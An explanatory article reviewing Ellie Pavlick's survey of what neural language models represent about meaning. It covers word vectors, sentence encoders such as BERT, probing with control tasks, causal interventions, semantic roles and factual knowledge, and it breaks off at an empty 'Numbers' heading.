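# Ellie Pavlick's "Semantic Structure in Deep Learning": what neural language models represent about meaning

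## The review and the models it covers

A neural language model is a computer program that learns to predict words by training on large collections of text. It represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, and researchers disagree about how much meaning those numbers capture. Pavlick (2022) reviewed the evidence for linguists in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*. She concluded that newer models encode considerably more about word meanings and the world than older models did, but still fall short at combining those meanings into sentences.

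Ellie Pavlick is an associate professor of computer science and of linguistics at Brown University and directs a National Science Foundation institute on AI assistants, according to her staff profile (Brown University, *Ellie Pavlick*). She was also working at Google DeepMind when Quanta Magazine interviewed her in 2024 for *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* Her review appeared online in the *Annual Review of Linguistics* in November 2021 and in the journal's 2022 volume. A year earlier, the journal had published Linzen and Baroni's (2021) survey *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, which concluded that neural networks learn a surprising amount of syntax but fall short of human competence. Pavlick took up the corresponding question about meaning. She criticized work on these models for engaging too little with semantic theory, which made it hard to tell real progress in modeling meaning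 from better memorization of text statistics.

### From words to sentences

The older and newer models both rely on the distributional hypothesis. In Pavlick's wording, the contexts in which people use a word define its meaning. She traces the idea to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, and Lapata and Mitchell, in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, quote Firth's slogan: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Many researchers assume only that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings, which is how Mitchell and Lapata (2010) describe the working assumption in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*. That could be true even if meaning itself consisted of something else, such as a link between words and things. The assumption also has exceptions, such as *hot* and *cold*, which appear in much the same sentences but have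 opposite meanings. Such cases show why some authors, as *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) notes, distinguish distributional similarity from semantic similarity.

The hypothesis does not require contexts to be text. Pavlick points out that one could in principle record the sights or emotions that accompany a word. In practice, researchers count neighboring words because text is plentiful and needs little human labeling.

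A distributional semantics model does this counting and represents each word as a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The simplest kind looks at a small window of text, perhaps two words to either side, and records how often each neighbor appears there. The counts in this table are invented:

| | *fed* | *washed* | *parked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| *horse* | 4 | 3 | 0 |
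| *car* | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a word's vector. Researchers commonly compare two rows by cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For counts, the result runs from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions). Every row here has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². From the counts alone, with no information that dogs and horses are animals, *dog* and *horse* score (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96, while *dog* and *car* score (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25, or 0.48.

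A real count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most of those entries are zero. A word embedding packs similar information into a much shorter vector, often a few hundred numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. Researchers make embeddings either by compressing the table of counts or by training a neural network to predict which words occur together. Linzen and Baroni give a toy example with (1, 2.5, 3) for *table*, (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for *desk* and (2.1, −3, 4) for *dog*. The cosine similarity is 0.998 for *table* and *desk* and 0.30 for *table* and *dog*. After compression, nobody can tell what the third number stands for, whereas in the table of counts it stands for *parked*. Pavlick reports that embeddings nevertheless explain the data better across many tasks.

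Count vectors and embeddings of this sort are both static, meaning each word gets one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money therefore have the same vector.

To get from words to sentences, these models need an explicit rule for combining vectors. The easiest rule is addition. Suppose *house* is (1, 4) and *boat* is (3, 2). Then *house boat* is (1+3, 4+2) = (4, 6), and *boat house* is (3+1, 2+4) = (4, 6) as well, although one is a boat and the other a building. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry has the same defect. So does any longer sum: "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" come out identical. (Pairs like that one still matter. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports a brain-imaging study suggesting that large language models organize meaning differently from people when it depends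 on word order.)

A richer method borrows from formal semantics, where an adjective is a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns a new meaning. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, represented nouns as vectors and each adjective as a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one vector into another. If *boat* is the vector (3, 2) and the matrix for *red* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), then *red boat* is (1×3 + 1×2, 0×3 + 2×2) = (5, 4). The matrix acts on the noun vector, so the two words can't be swapped. Baroni and Zamparelli learned their matrices from text, and their method outperformed competing methods on adjective–noun pairs.

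The approach did not scale up to whole sentences, partly because it required too many numbers. If a noun takes 300 numbers, an adjective takes 300 × 300, or 90,000, and a verb that combines a subject with an object to give another 300-number vector takes 27 million. Few words occur often enough in any body of text to estimate that many values. Pavlick stresses another problem, which is that the sentence representations vary in size and shape with the sentence's length and structure. She adds that simply adding word vectors together worked better in practice. This was surprising because addition ignores word order, and some researchers suspected that the tests of the time rarely depended on anything except vocabulary. Pavlick judges that compositional models of this kind never produced a workable language system outside toy settings.

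### From sentences to words

Pavlick calls the newer models sentence encodings and distinguishes them from older ones by their priority, which is representing sentences rather than words. They are all deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little after each example to reduce the error. What a network learns therefore depends heavily on the task that defines the error.

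The first sentence encodings turned a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed length. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained a model called SkipThought on about 11,000 novels. It applies the distributional hypothesis to whole sentences rather than words, with the neighboring sentences as context. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates a vector after each word. Two other networks are trained to reproduce the sentences before and after it from the final vector. After training, researchers discard these two networks and keep the vector, which has 2,400 numbers in the basic versions.

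Because a recurrent network reads words in order, its vectors for *house boat* and *boat house* can now differ, though not necessarily in the right way. Kiros and colleagues used sentence vectors from such a network to predict how closely related people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. The predicted score for "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" was 4.4, but people rated the pair 2.6. The first sentence and a near-paraphrase of it, with *acrobatics* in place of *tricks*, also got a predicted score of 4.4.

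InferSent was trained on a labeled task instead of on predicting neighboring text. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), Conneau, Kiela and colleagues trained it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used 570,000 pairs of English sentences that people had marked as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The same encoder reads the two sentences separately and produces a vector for each. A small classifier then receives the two vectors, their entry-by-entry product and their absolute difference, and chooses a label. The useful output is again one vector per sentence, with 4,096 numbers. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) describes such models as close to a blank slate because, apart from the biases of a recurrent network, whatever InferSent represents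 about sentence structure has to come from its training data.

ELMo, released in 2018, gave up on squeezing a sentence into one vector. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained it as a language model, on about 30 million sentences that needed no labels. One half of the network reads forward and predicts the next word; the other half reads backward and predicts the previous one. Training of this general sort, done before anyone has a particular application in mind, is called pretraining. ELMo's output is a set of vectors for every word in the sentence. Pavlick counts two per word, one for each recurrent layer. Peters and colleagues count three, because they include the input layer, which doesn't yet depend on context. For use in an application they merge the three into one:

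ELMo vector = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the layers' vectors, the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each application learns its own weights, so a task that needs mostly grammatical information can draw on different layers from one that needs word senses.

Contextualized embeddings changed word representations by representing tokens rather than types. Linguists use "type" for the word as such and "token" for one occurrence of it. Pavlick's example, "The black cat chased the brown cat", has two tokens of the type *cat*. A static embedding gives both tokens the same vector, while a contextualized model such as ELMo gives each its own, so the vector for *bank* near *river* can differ from the vector for *bank* near *loan*.

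Google released BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) later the same year. Pavlick notes that researchers interested in syntax and semantics have analyzed it more than any other model of this family. BERT uses a newer design, the transformer, which doesn't read from left to right. For every token, a mechanism called self-attention computes how much weight to give each of the other tokens and mixes their vectors in those proportions. The next layer repeats this with the mixed vectors. Self-attention doesn't register order, so BERT adds a vector for each token's position to the input.

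BERT has two training tasks. In the main one, the network has to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides, as a reader would supply *cat* in "The ___ purred loudly". The program replaces most of the chosen tokens with a blank, but swaps some for a random word and leaves others unchanged, because blanks never occur in later applications. Pavlick describes the other task, a little loosely, as predicting the next sentence. The network sees two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first. In half the cases it did, and in the rest the second passage is random.

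BERT produces one vector per token at each layer. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version, which has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), and 1,024 in the larger, which has 340 million. BERT also produces a vector for a special marker at the start of the input. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector, though it looks like a summary of the whole input, is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning, the further training that adapts all of the network's weights to a particular task.

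GPT-3, the largest model Pavlick discusses, combines ELMo's forward task with BERT's architecture. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it on 300 billion tokens of text to predict the next token from the preceding ones. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and generates text by choosing one and repeating the process. Like BERT, it has an internal vector for each token at each layer, but these vectors can reflect only the text to the left. In "the bank of the river", GPT-3's vector for *bank* cannot draw on *river*, whereas BERT's can. Instead of fine-tuning the model, Brown and colleagues put an instruction or a few worked examples into the text it was to continue.

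The review rests on a contrast between older, bottom-up models and newer, top-down ones. The older models fix the meanings of words, then apply a stated rule to build phrases and sentences. The newer models are trained to process whole sentences, and both the word vectors and the way they combine emerge from that training. A linguist could read the theory of composition in the design of the adjective matrices, but BERT's design includes no explicit theory of this kind, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the network contains anything like a lexicon or a rule of combination.

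The line between top-down models and the others is not sharp. SkipThought and InferSent still start from a fixed set of word vectors, as Pavlick acknowledges, and InferSent takes its vectors from an older embedding method. Even BERT starts with one learned vector for each of 30,000 word pieces, which it then adjusts for context. The top-down description fits ELMo and its successors best.

### Size and memorization

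The models changed in size as well as design. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. Pavlick cautions that the newer models may succeed because they represent language better, or simply because they have more room to memorize which words go together, and that these explanations are hard to separate.

The GPT-3 experiments illustrate the difficulty. Brown and colleagues tried to filter test questions out of the training text, but a bug left some overlaps, and retraining would have cost too much. Their later analysis found little effect on most of the tests and flagged a few where the scores might be inflated. That analysis addresses a narrower concern than Pavlick's, since a model can correctly answer a question that wasn't in its training text by relying on familiar combinations of words. Brown and colleagues also trained eight models of different sizes,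 from 125 million parameters up, on the same number of tokens, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Either better representations or a larger memory would produce that pattern. Pavlick wrote that nobody had yet run the controlled experiments needed to determine whether large models represent language in a fundamentally different way from small ones.

She had a similar reservation about fine-tuning, which usually improves performance on the task at hand but also specializes the network's top layers, leaving less linguistic information in them. Examining BERT before and after fine-tuning may therefore lead to different conclusions, and Pavlick asked readers to treat the review's findings, good and bad, as open to revision.

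## How researchers test a model for meaning

Researchers have to define semantic structure before they can test whether a model encodes it, and Pavlick observes that linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have not agreed on a definition. Researchers therefore differ in what they count as evidence. The review sorts the tests into three kinds: benchmark tasks, targeted tests, and probes of a model's internal vectors. They can be compared on a single question, whether a model distinguishes who saw whom in "The man saw the elephant". In the review's terms, the man is the agent of the seeing and the elephant is the patient.

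### Benchmarks, minimal pairs and probes

A benchmark is a large standard set of examples of a useful task, such as translation, question answering or natural language inference. For inference, the input might be the premise "The man saw the elephant at the zoo" and the hypothesis "The man saw an animal", and the score is the percentage of pairs that the model labels correctly. Pavlick reports that few researchers take a high score as proof of understanding, but many assume that a model that keeps improving on hard tasks must be getting better at representing meaning. However, the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their accidental patterns. If *sleeping* occurs more often in false sentences than in true ones, a model can gain points by using that word alone as a cue. In the zoo example, a model could get the right answer without distinguishing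 who saw whom.

In a targeted test, researchers write their own examples so that the right answer depends on the feature they are testing. They often use minimal pairs, which differ in that feature and as little else as possible. For example, "The elephant was seen by the man" entails "The man saw the elephant", but "The man was seen by the elephant" does not. The two premises contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give both the same label and get one wrong.

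Researchers can run such tests on models that predict words without training them on inference. In one of the review's examples, "a robin is a ___", they compare the probabilities of *bird* and *tree*, then add *not* and compare them again. For the elephant example, they could compare the probabilities of *man* and *elephant* as continuations of "The man saw the elephant. The one who was seen was the ___".

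A right answer on a targeted test can mislead, since a model might reject "The book read the student" only because books don't read. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the information or may have it and fail to use it.

Probing classifiers bypass the model's answers and look for the information in its vectors. To probe BERT for agents and patients, researchers would proceed as follows:

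1. Collect sentences in which people have marked the agent and patient of each verb.
2. Run the sentences through BERT, leaving its weights unchanged, and save the vectors for each noun and its verb at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small classifier to label each noun as agent or patient from those vectors alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences and new words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT's vector for *man* is (3, 1) in "The man saw the elephant" and (1, 2) in "The elephant saw the man", and that training gives the probe the weights 1 and −1. A positive weighted sum means agent, and a negative one means patient. The sums are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe labels both correctly. Static embeddings would give *man* and *saw* the same vectors in both sentences, so the probe would have to give *man* the same label each time and could not score above 50% on a balanced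 set of such reversals. If the probe does much better with BERT's vectors, researchers say that those vectors encode the distinction between agent and patient.

### Control tasks

Pavlick warns, in a single sentence, that probes are prone to false positives. The warning matters because much of her positive evidence comes from probes. A probe is itself a trained model, so even if the vectors only listed the sentence's words in order, a large enough probe with enough examples could learn English grammar on its own. Its accuracy would then not be evidence about the model that produced the vectors.

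Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word type a tag at random, and the word kept that tag in every context. *Elephant* might always count as an adverb and *saw* as a plural noun. No grammar could predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

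selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe (one that computes only weighted sums) trained on vectors from ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's success is weak evidence about ELMo because the probe can learn almost any labeling. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

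This kind of control task guards against memorized words but not against every shortcut. The agent usually comes first in English, so a probe for agents could score well by detecting a noun's position. Researchers would need to test passive sentences or add a separate control to rule that out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Those tags depend on the word's identity, which a model's vectors encode. The paper's method, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other checks had pointed to high selectivity. Control tasks have still remained standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, presents them as the baseline for probes.

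### Structure that models ignore

Even if a model's vectors distinguish agents from patients, its answers may not depend on that distinction. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models use a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They wrote templates to generate HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. On half of the pairs, this shortcut or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. They chose nouns such as *judge* and *actor*, which are plausible as both subjects and objects, so that models could not use plausibility to find the answer.

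After fine-tuning on MNLI, a large inference dataset, BERT correctly labeled 84.1% of MNLI test pairs. It scored 0% on HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", although guessing would give 50%. It also scored 0% on passives that did not entail the hypothesis. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Among MNLI's training pairs, 2,158 supported the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. They thought BERT probably had information about subjects and objects, because the same version had done well at making verbs agree with their subjects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT performed very well on HANS. In one follow-up, they left all the subject–object swaps out of the added examples, and BERT still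 got every swap right. But when they left out passives that entail the hypothesis, BERT got every one of those wrong, probably because the remaining passives had taught it that a passive premise means "no entailment".

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, went further and scrambled the sentences in each test pair, making 100 versions in which no word kept its place. They gave these to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, also trained on MNLI. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave at least one scrambled version the original pair's correct label. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a program guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in a hundred tries.

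A more informative figure is the average share of scrambled versions that RoBERTa labeled correctly when it had been right about the original, which was 70.7%. A model that ignored word order completely would score 100%, and guessing would give about 33%. Pavlick's summary that such models do "perfectly well" on scrambled sentences is therefore too strong, but RoBERTa clearly depended much less on word order than people do. On a set of scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly, two experts got 58% and 38% right. The correct answer for a scrambled pair is also debatable, since Sinha and colleagues point out that a scrambled sentence arguably has no meaning, in which case nothing follows from it.

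### Can good representations produce bad answers?

Pavlick treats these as serious failures but disputes what they imply about representations. On her account, training simultaneously shapes how a model converts text into internal representations and how it converts those representations into behavior, such as an inference label. If probes find semantic roles in the representations and the model still answers wrongly, she suspects that the fault lies in the conversion into behavior. Such a model would not be a complete theory of understanding, but linguists could still learn something from its representations. The HANS results fit this account fairly well, since training on MNLI did so little to make BERT use what it encoded.

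If this reply is used to blame every wrong answer on the conversion of representations into behavior, no behavior could count as evidence that the representations themselves are at fault. A well-designed probe could still provide such evidence by doing no better than chance, or no better on the trained model than on one with random weights. Pavlick reports weak probe results for the older fixed-length sentence vectors.

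Fast learning during retraining shows that a network can pick up the distinction from the added examples, but it leaves open whether BERT had it beforehand. A model that already encodes the roles should need only a few examples to start using them, and BERT did learn quickly from the HANS-like examples. But so did two of the older models in the study, which had none of BERT's pretraining and also got every withheld swap right.

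Pavlick returned to the argument in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), this time using the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone or something does on a particular occasion. A person who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar. She argued that a language model's successes and failures reveal little about whether it could be a model of human understanding until researchers can describe the representations and processes behind them. This is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people, whose brains are much harder to inspect. Pavlick accepts that, because a system that nobody understands can't explain human language. The standard applies equally to claims that models work like people and to claims that they don't, so she called the debate "anybody's game". (The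 article makes a parallel case about grounding.)

Her standard also makes the review's evidence look weaker, because a probe can show that information is available in a vector but not that the model uses it. Pavlick concedes in the 2023 article that without evidence of a causal role, critics could dismiss apparently symbolic representations as "purely epiphenomenal", meaning by-products that don't affect what the model does.

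### Changing the network's internal state

A causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses information that it represents. Suppose a model reads "The man saw the elephant. Who was seen?" and answers *elephant*. A researcher suspects that part of its internal state stores who was seen. She runs the model on "The elephant saw the man. Who was seen?", copies that part of the state, and pastes it into the original run, leaving the rest unchanged. If she is right, the answer should change to *man*. If it stays *elephant*, she has no evidence that the model uses that part to answer this question, even if a probe can read the information there accurately. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention or activation patching. They repeat it over many pairs of sentences and report how often the answer changes as predicted, a score called interchange-intervention accuracy.

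Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Probes address the first condition, and interventions address the second. The third gives researchers a way to test Pavlick's reply. When a model wrongly accepts "The elephant saw the man", they can check what the relevant state contains. If the state has the participants in the right roles and the model ignores them, the error lies in the conversion into behavior. If the state has the participants reversed, and reversing them back corrects the answer, the error lies in the representation.

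An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a network can store the same information in several places. Researchers often try to erase a concept by removing one direction from the vectors, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this does not test whether the model needs that concept.

Positive results are easier to interpret. Pavlick (2024), in *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models*, described an experiment from her lab on how a model gets from *Poland* to *Warsaw*. The model might have memorized that pair, or it might apply a general capital-of operation. The researchers took the internal step that produced *Warsaw* and applied it while the model was reading a nonsense string containing the word *China*. The model produced *Beijing*, as expected if the operation is general.

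Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise look for a causal role before they compare an internal feature with a human concept. Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Researchers had found a feature in it that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. The feature can evidently drive the output, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by inserting only values that the network produces on real inputs.

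*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combined interventions with control tasks. The researchers copied internal states from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning into runs in which it had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which copied states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. To account for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than these controls for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. The study concerns reasoning, not semantic roles, but the same kind of control could help check whether a probe for agents and patients relies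 on word position.

Interventions have a weakness similar to that of overly powerful probes. A concept such as "the participant who was seen" is rarely represented by its own set of neurons, so before swapping anything, researchers usually apply a mathematical map that rearranges the state into separate parts, one for each variable in their hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can align any network with any algorithm. They also tested maps on untrained language models with random weights, using a task of completing sentences like "Anna and Tom found a ticket, and Tom gave it to ___". The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, so a perfect score can't by itself show that a network carries out the algorithm.

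The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear functions. Sutter and colleagues agree that this restriction blocks their result, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and some small networks do not. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps find spurious pathways. In one case, a map made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations is stricter, but rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in the more demanding tasks.

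Geiger and colleagues also reply more generally. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map lets researchers control the output, but they don't think every such map explains much. A good explanation should predict what the model does in cases that weren't used to find the map. If researchers fit a map on sentences about seeing, it should also predict what happens when they swap the participants in sentences about chasing or thanking, and in passive sentences. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models handled unfamiliar versions of a task.

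The complexity of the map may also be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps could achieve a perfect alignment, which suggests that the network itself was doing more of the computation. But they see no principled way to decide how complex a map is too complex.

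## Word meaning, factual knowledge and reference

Static embeddings are in effect a built-in lexicon, with one entry per word. It is less clear whether a model with contextualized embeddings, such as BERT, has anything like a stable entry for *bank* or *cat*, but Pavlick judged the evidence more positive than negative. She judged the evidence on factual knowledge much the same way and the evidence on numbers mostly negative. She left the connection between words and things for later work.

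### Is there a lexicon?

Researchers can build a word's type vector by averaging its token vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT's vectors for three occurrences of *bank* are (4, 1) and (5, 1) in sentences about money and (0, 4) in a sentence about a river. The type vector for *bank* is their average, (3, 2). Vulić and colleagues (2020), whose work Pavlick describes, averaged BERT's vectors for randomly sampled occurrences of each word and compared the results with FastText, an older model with static vectors. They used traditional tests of word meaning, such as rating the similarity of two words, completing analogies, and distinguishing synonyms from pairs like *robin* and *bird*, where one word names a broader category. The best averaged BERT vectors generally beat the static ones, although the results varied a lot by language.

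Averaging loses the distinction between a word's senses. The vector (3, 2) describes neither kind of bank, and it would shift if the sample included more uses about rivers. Chronis and Erk (2020) allowed several vectors per word and got similarly good results. Individual token vectors also distinguish senses. ELMo's developers, and later Reif and colleagues (2019), found that such vectors could compete with the best earlier systems for identifying word senses, without any training for that purpose. Nair and colleagues (2020) compared the vectors with human judgments. In both, the two senses of *bank* were less alike than the animal and meat senses of *chicken*.

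However, BERT's token vectors do not always group by word or sense. When Mickus and colleagues (2020) grouped the vectors by similarity, 25% of the tokens were grouped with a different word. Word senses explain part of this, but much of it comes from BERT's training on pairs of passages, because the vectors partly reflect which passage a word appeared in. Yenicelik and colleagues (2020) found that even a single sense can split into separate clusters. *Arms* formed one cluster for happy contexts ("swooped up into her arms") and another for unhappy ones ("handcuffed arms").

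Pavlick replied that nobody could yet say whether such splits were "a feature or a bug". Linguists drew up the dictionary senses, and people's mental entries for words may be organized differently. If BERT's clusters are a good model of those entries, sentiment should affect how people process *arms*, and only experiments on people can show whether it does. This reply is reasonable for *arms* but much less convincing for the split between first and second passages, which reflects how Google trained BERT and has no obvious counterpart in a reader's mind.

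Later work also examines opposites such as *hot* and *cold*, the problem cases for the distributional hypothesis. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used linear probes to distinguish kinds of relation between words. Opposites were the easiest to identify, followed by the relation between a narrower and a broader term, and then synonyms. The probes did better on larger models. Changing the internal features associated with these relations had strong, reliable effects on Llama 3.1, but weaker and less stable ones on the smaller models.

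### Who did what to whom

A speaker who knows the verb *serve* also knows that it involves someone who serves and someone who is served. Ettinger (2020) tested BERT on pairs such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" and the same sentence with *customer* and *waitress* swapped. The words are identical, so a model has to use their order to detect that the second version is odd. According to Pavlick, BERT ranked the expected completion above the unlikely one 86% of the time, though its first choice rarely matched people's.

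Earlier models did worse. When Ettinger and colleagues (2016, 2018) probed fixed-length sentence vectors for agents and patients, accuracies were in the mid-60s, where guessing gives 50%. Tenney and colleagues (2019), including Pavlick, found that ELMo and BERT captured semantic roles significantly better than static vectors did. Li and colleagues (2021) found that a noun's vector could reflect the result of an event. After "you remove the key from the chest", the vector for *chest* contained information about whether the chest was empty.

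The results on verb alternations conflict. English speakers can say "she will spray the wall with paint" or "she will spray paint onto the wall", and other verbs of the same class allow the same switch. Thrush and colleagues (2020) taught BERT made-up verbs in one of the two patterns, then tested the verbs in the other. On average, BERT gave valid sentences significantly higher probabilities than invalid ones. Kann and colleagues (2019) had found performance at chance for several verb classes, but they used a less standard sentence encoder and a different task, so Pavlick considered the two studies hard to compare. The disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

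Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran a harder test of semantic roles. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), all without fine-tuning, and chose events in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. One base sentence was "The lawyer saved the author". Its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", describes the same event, while "The author saved the lawyer" reverses the roles. In all four models, the vector for the base sentence was typically closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the passive. People typically rated the passive as more similar to the base sentence.

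Cosine similarity combines all the numbers in a vector, so a few of them could still encode the roles without affecting the total much. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles. They tested each classifier on constructions left out of its training. With the models' vectors, accuracy was mostly below 60%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy for the best layer, which was in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions.

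The results were different for BERT's attention weights. BERT computes 144 sets of these weights, one for each of its attention heads, and the best head supported 79% accuracy. In a similar but not identical test, in which people weren't asked about roles, 70.3% of them rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. BERT can evidently identify who did what to whom, but that information has little influence on the vector for the whole sentence.

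Earlier probes did much better, probably in part because they used the vectors of individual nouns and verbs, whereas Denning and colleagues mainly used one token per sentence. For BERT this was the special marker at the start, which BERT's developers had warned is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. The choice of token can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over all the tokens gave similar results. Another likely reason is that the earlier probes used ordinary text, where the roles can often be guessed from what is plausible.

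These models are also old. A newer study, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), used even smaller ones, with at most 57 million parameters in their transformer layers. Its probes suggest that semantic roles emerge during pretraining. However, disabling neurons that responded to agents hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones, so a neuron can respond to agents without helping the model handle them.

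### Facts and common sense

Someone who says that Detroit is the capital of Michigan may understand English well and be wrong only about Michigan. Pavlick uses this example to distinguish knowledge of the world from knowledge of language, though she admits that the two are hard to separate.

Researchers usually test factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts. Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave language models sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checked whether the most probable word was correct. They compared the models with knowledge bases, which are lists of facts such as (Dante, born in, Italy) that other programs had extracted from text. The models' accuracy was often below 20%, but Petroni and colleagues considered this a good result because the models recalled facts about as well as the best knowledge bases, although they weren't designed to do so.

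Scores for common knowledge were much higher. Ettinger found that BERT always ranked words like *bird* above words like *tree* when completing "a robin is a ___" and other prompts about typical members of a category. Da and Kasai (2019) probed BERT's vectors for properties of objects. Median accuracy was 100% for categories such as *is a fruit*, compared with 89% for static vectors. It was around 80% for less obvious properties such as *is upright*, nearly twice the figure for static vectors.

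Forbes and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was often within 10 points of human performance at linking objects to attributes (apples are edible) and attributes to uses (people can eat edible things). It did significantly worse at linking objects directly to uses (people can eat apples), even though that follows from the other two. People also found this task slightly harder.

Researchers could easily make the same models produce nonsense. Kassner and Schütze (2020) put a distracting word before a prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT answered *talk* instead of *fly*. A model might name the capital of Rhode Island when the blank came at the start of the sentence, but fail when it came at the end. Changing "a robin is a" to "robins are" also caused errors. In one of Ettinger's examples, snow had piled too high for the family to get the car out, and Albert's father handed him a ___.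 BERT suggested a note, a letter or a gun instead of a shovel.

Pavlick nevertheless read the evidence on facts as mostly positive. She argued that the errors came from how the models processed the sentence, and gave little reason to think the models had stored the wrong relation between birds and flying.

This defense works well for distracting words but less well against Cao and colleagues (2021), who hid the name of the person or place in the prompt and found that the models' predictions mostly stayed the same. If a model gives the same birthplace with or without *Dante* in the prompt, its answer is not evidence that it has stored anything about Dante. Some of the apparent recall in the early studies probably came from predicting what usually follows "was born in".

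Causal interventions provide better evidence. In her 2023 article, Pavlick cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed a model's internal record of Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model's predictions about his professional accomplishments shifted accordingly. Guessing based only on the wording of a prompt would not explain this change.

### Numbers

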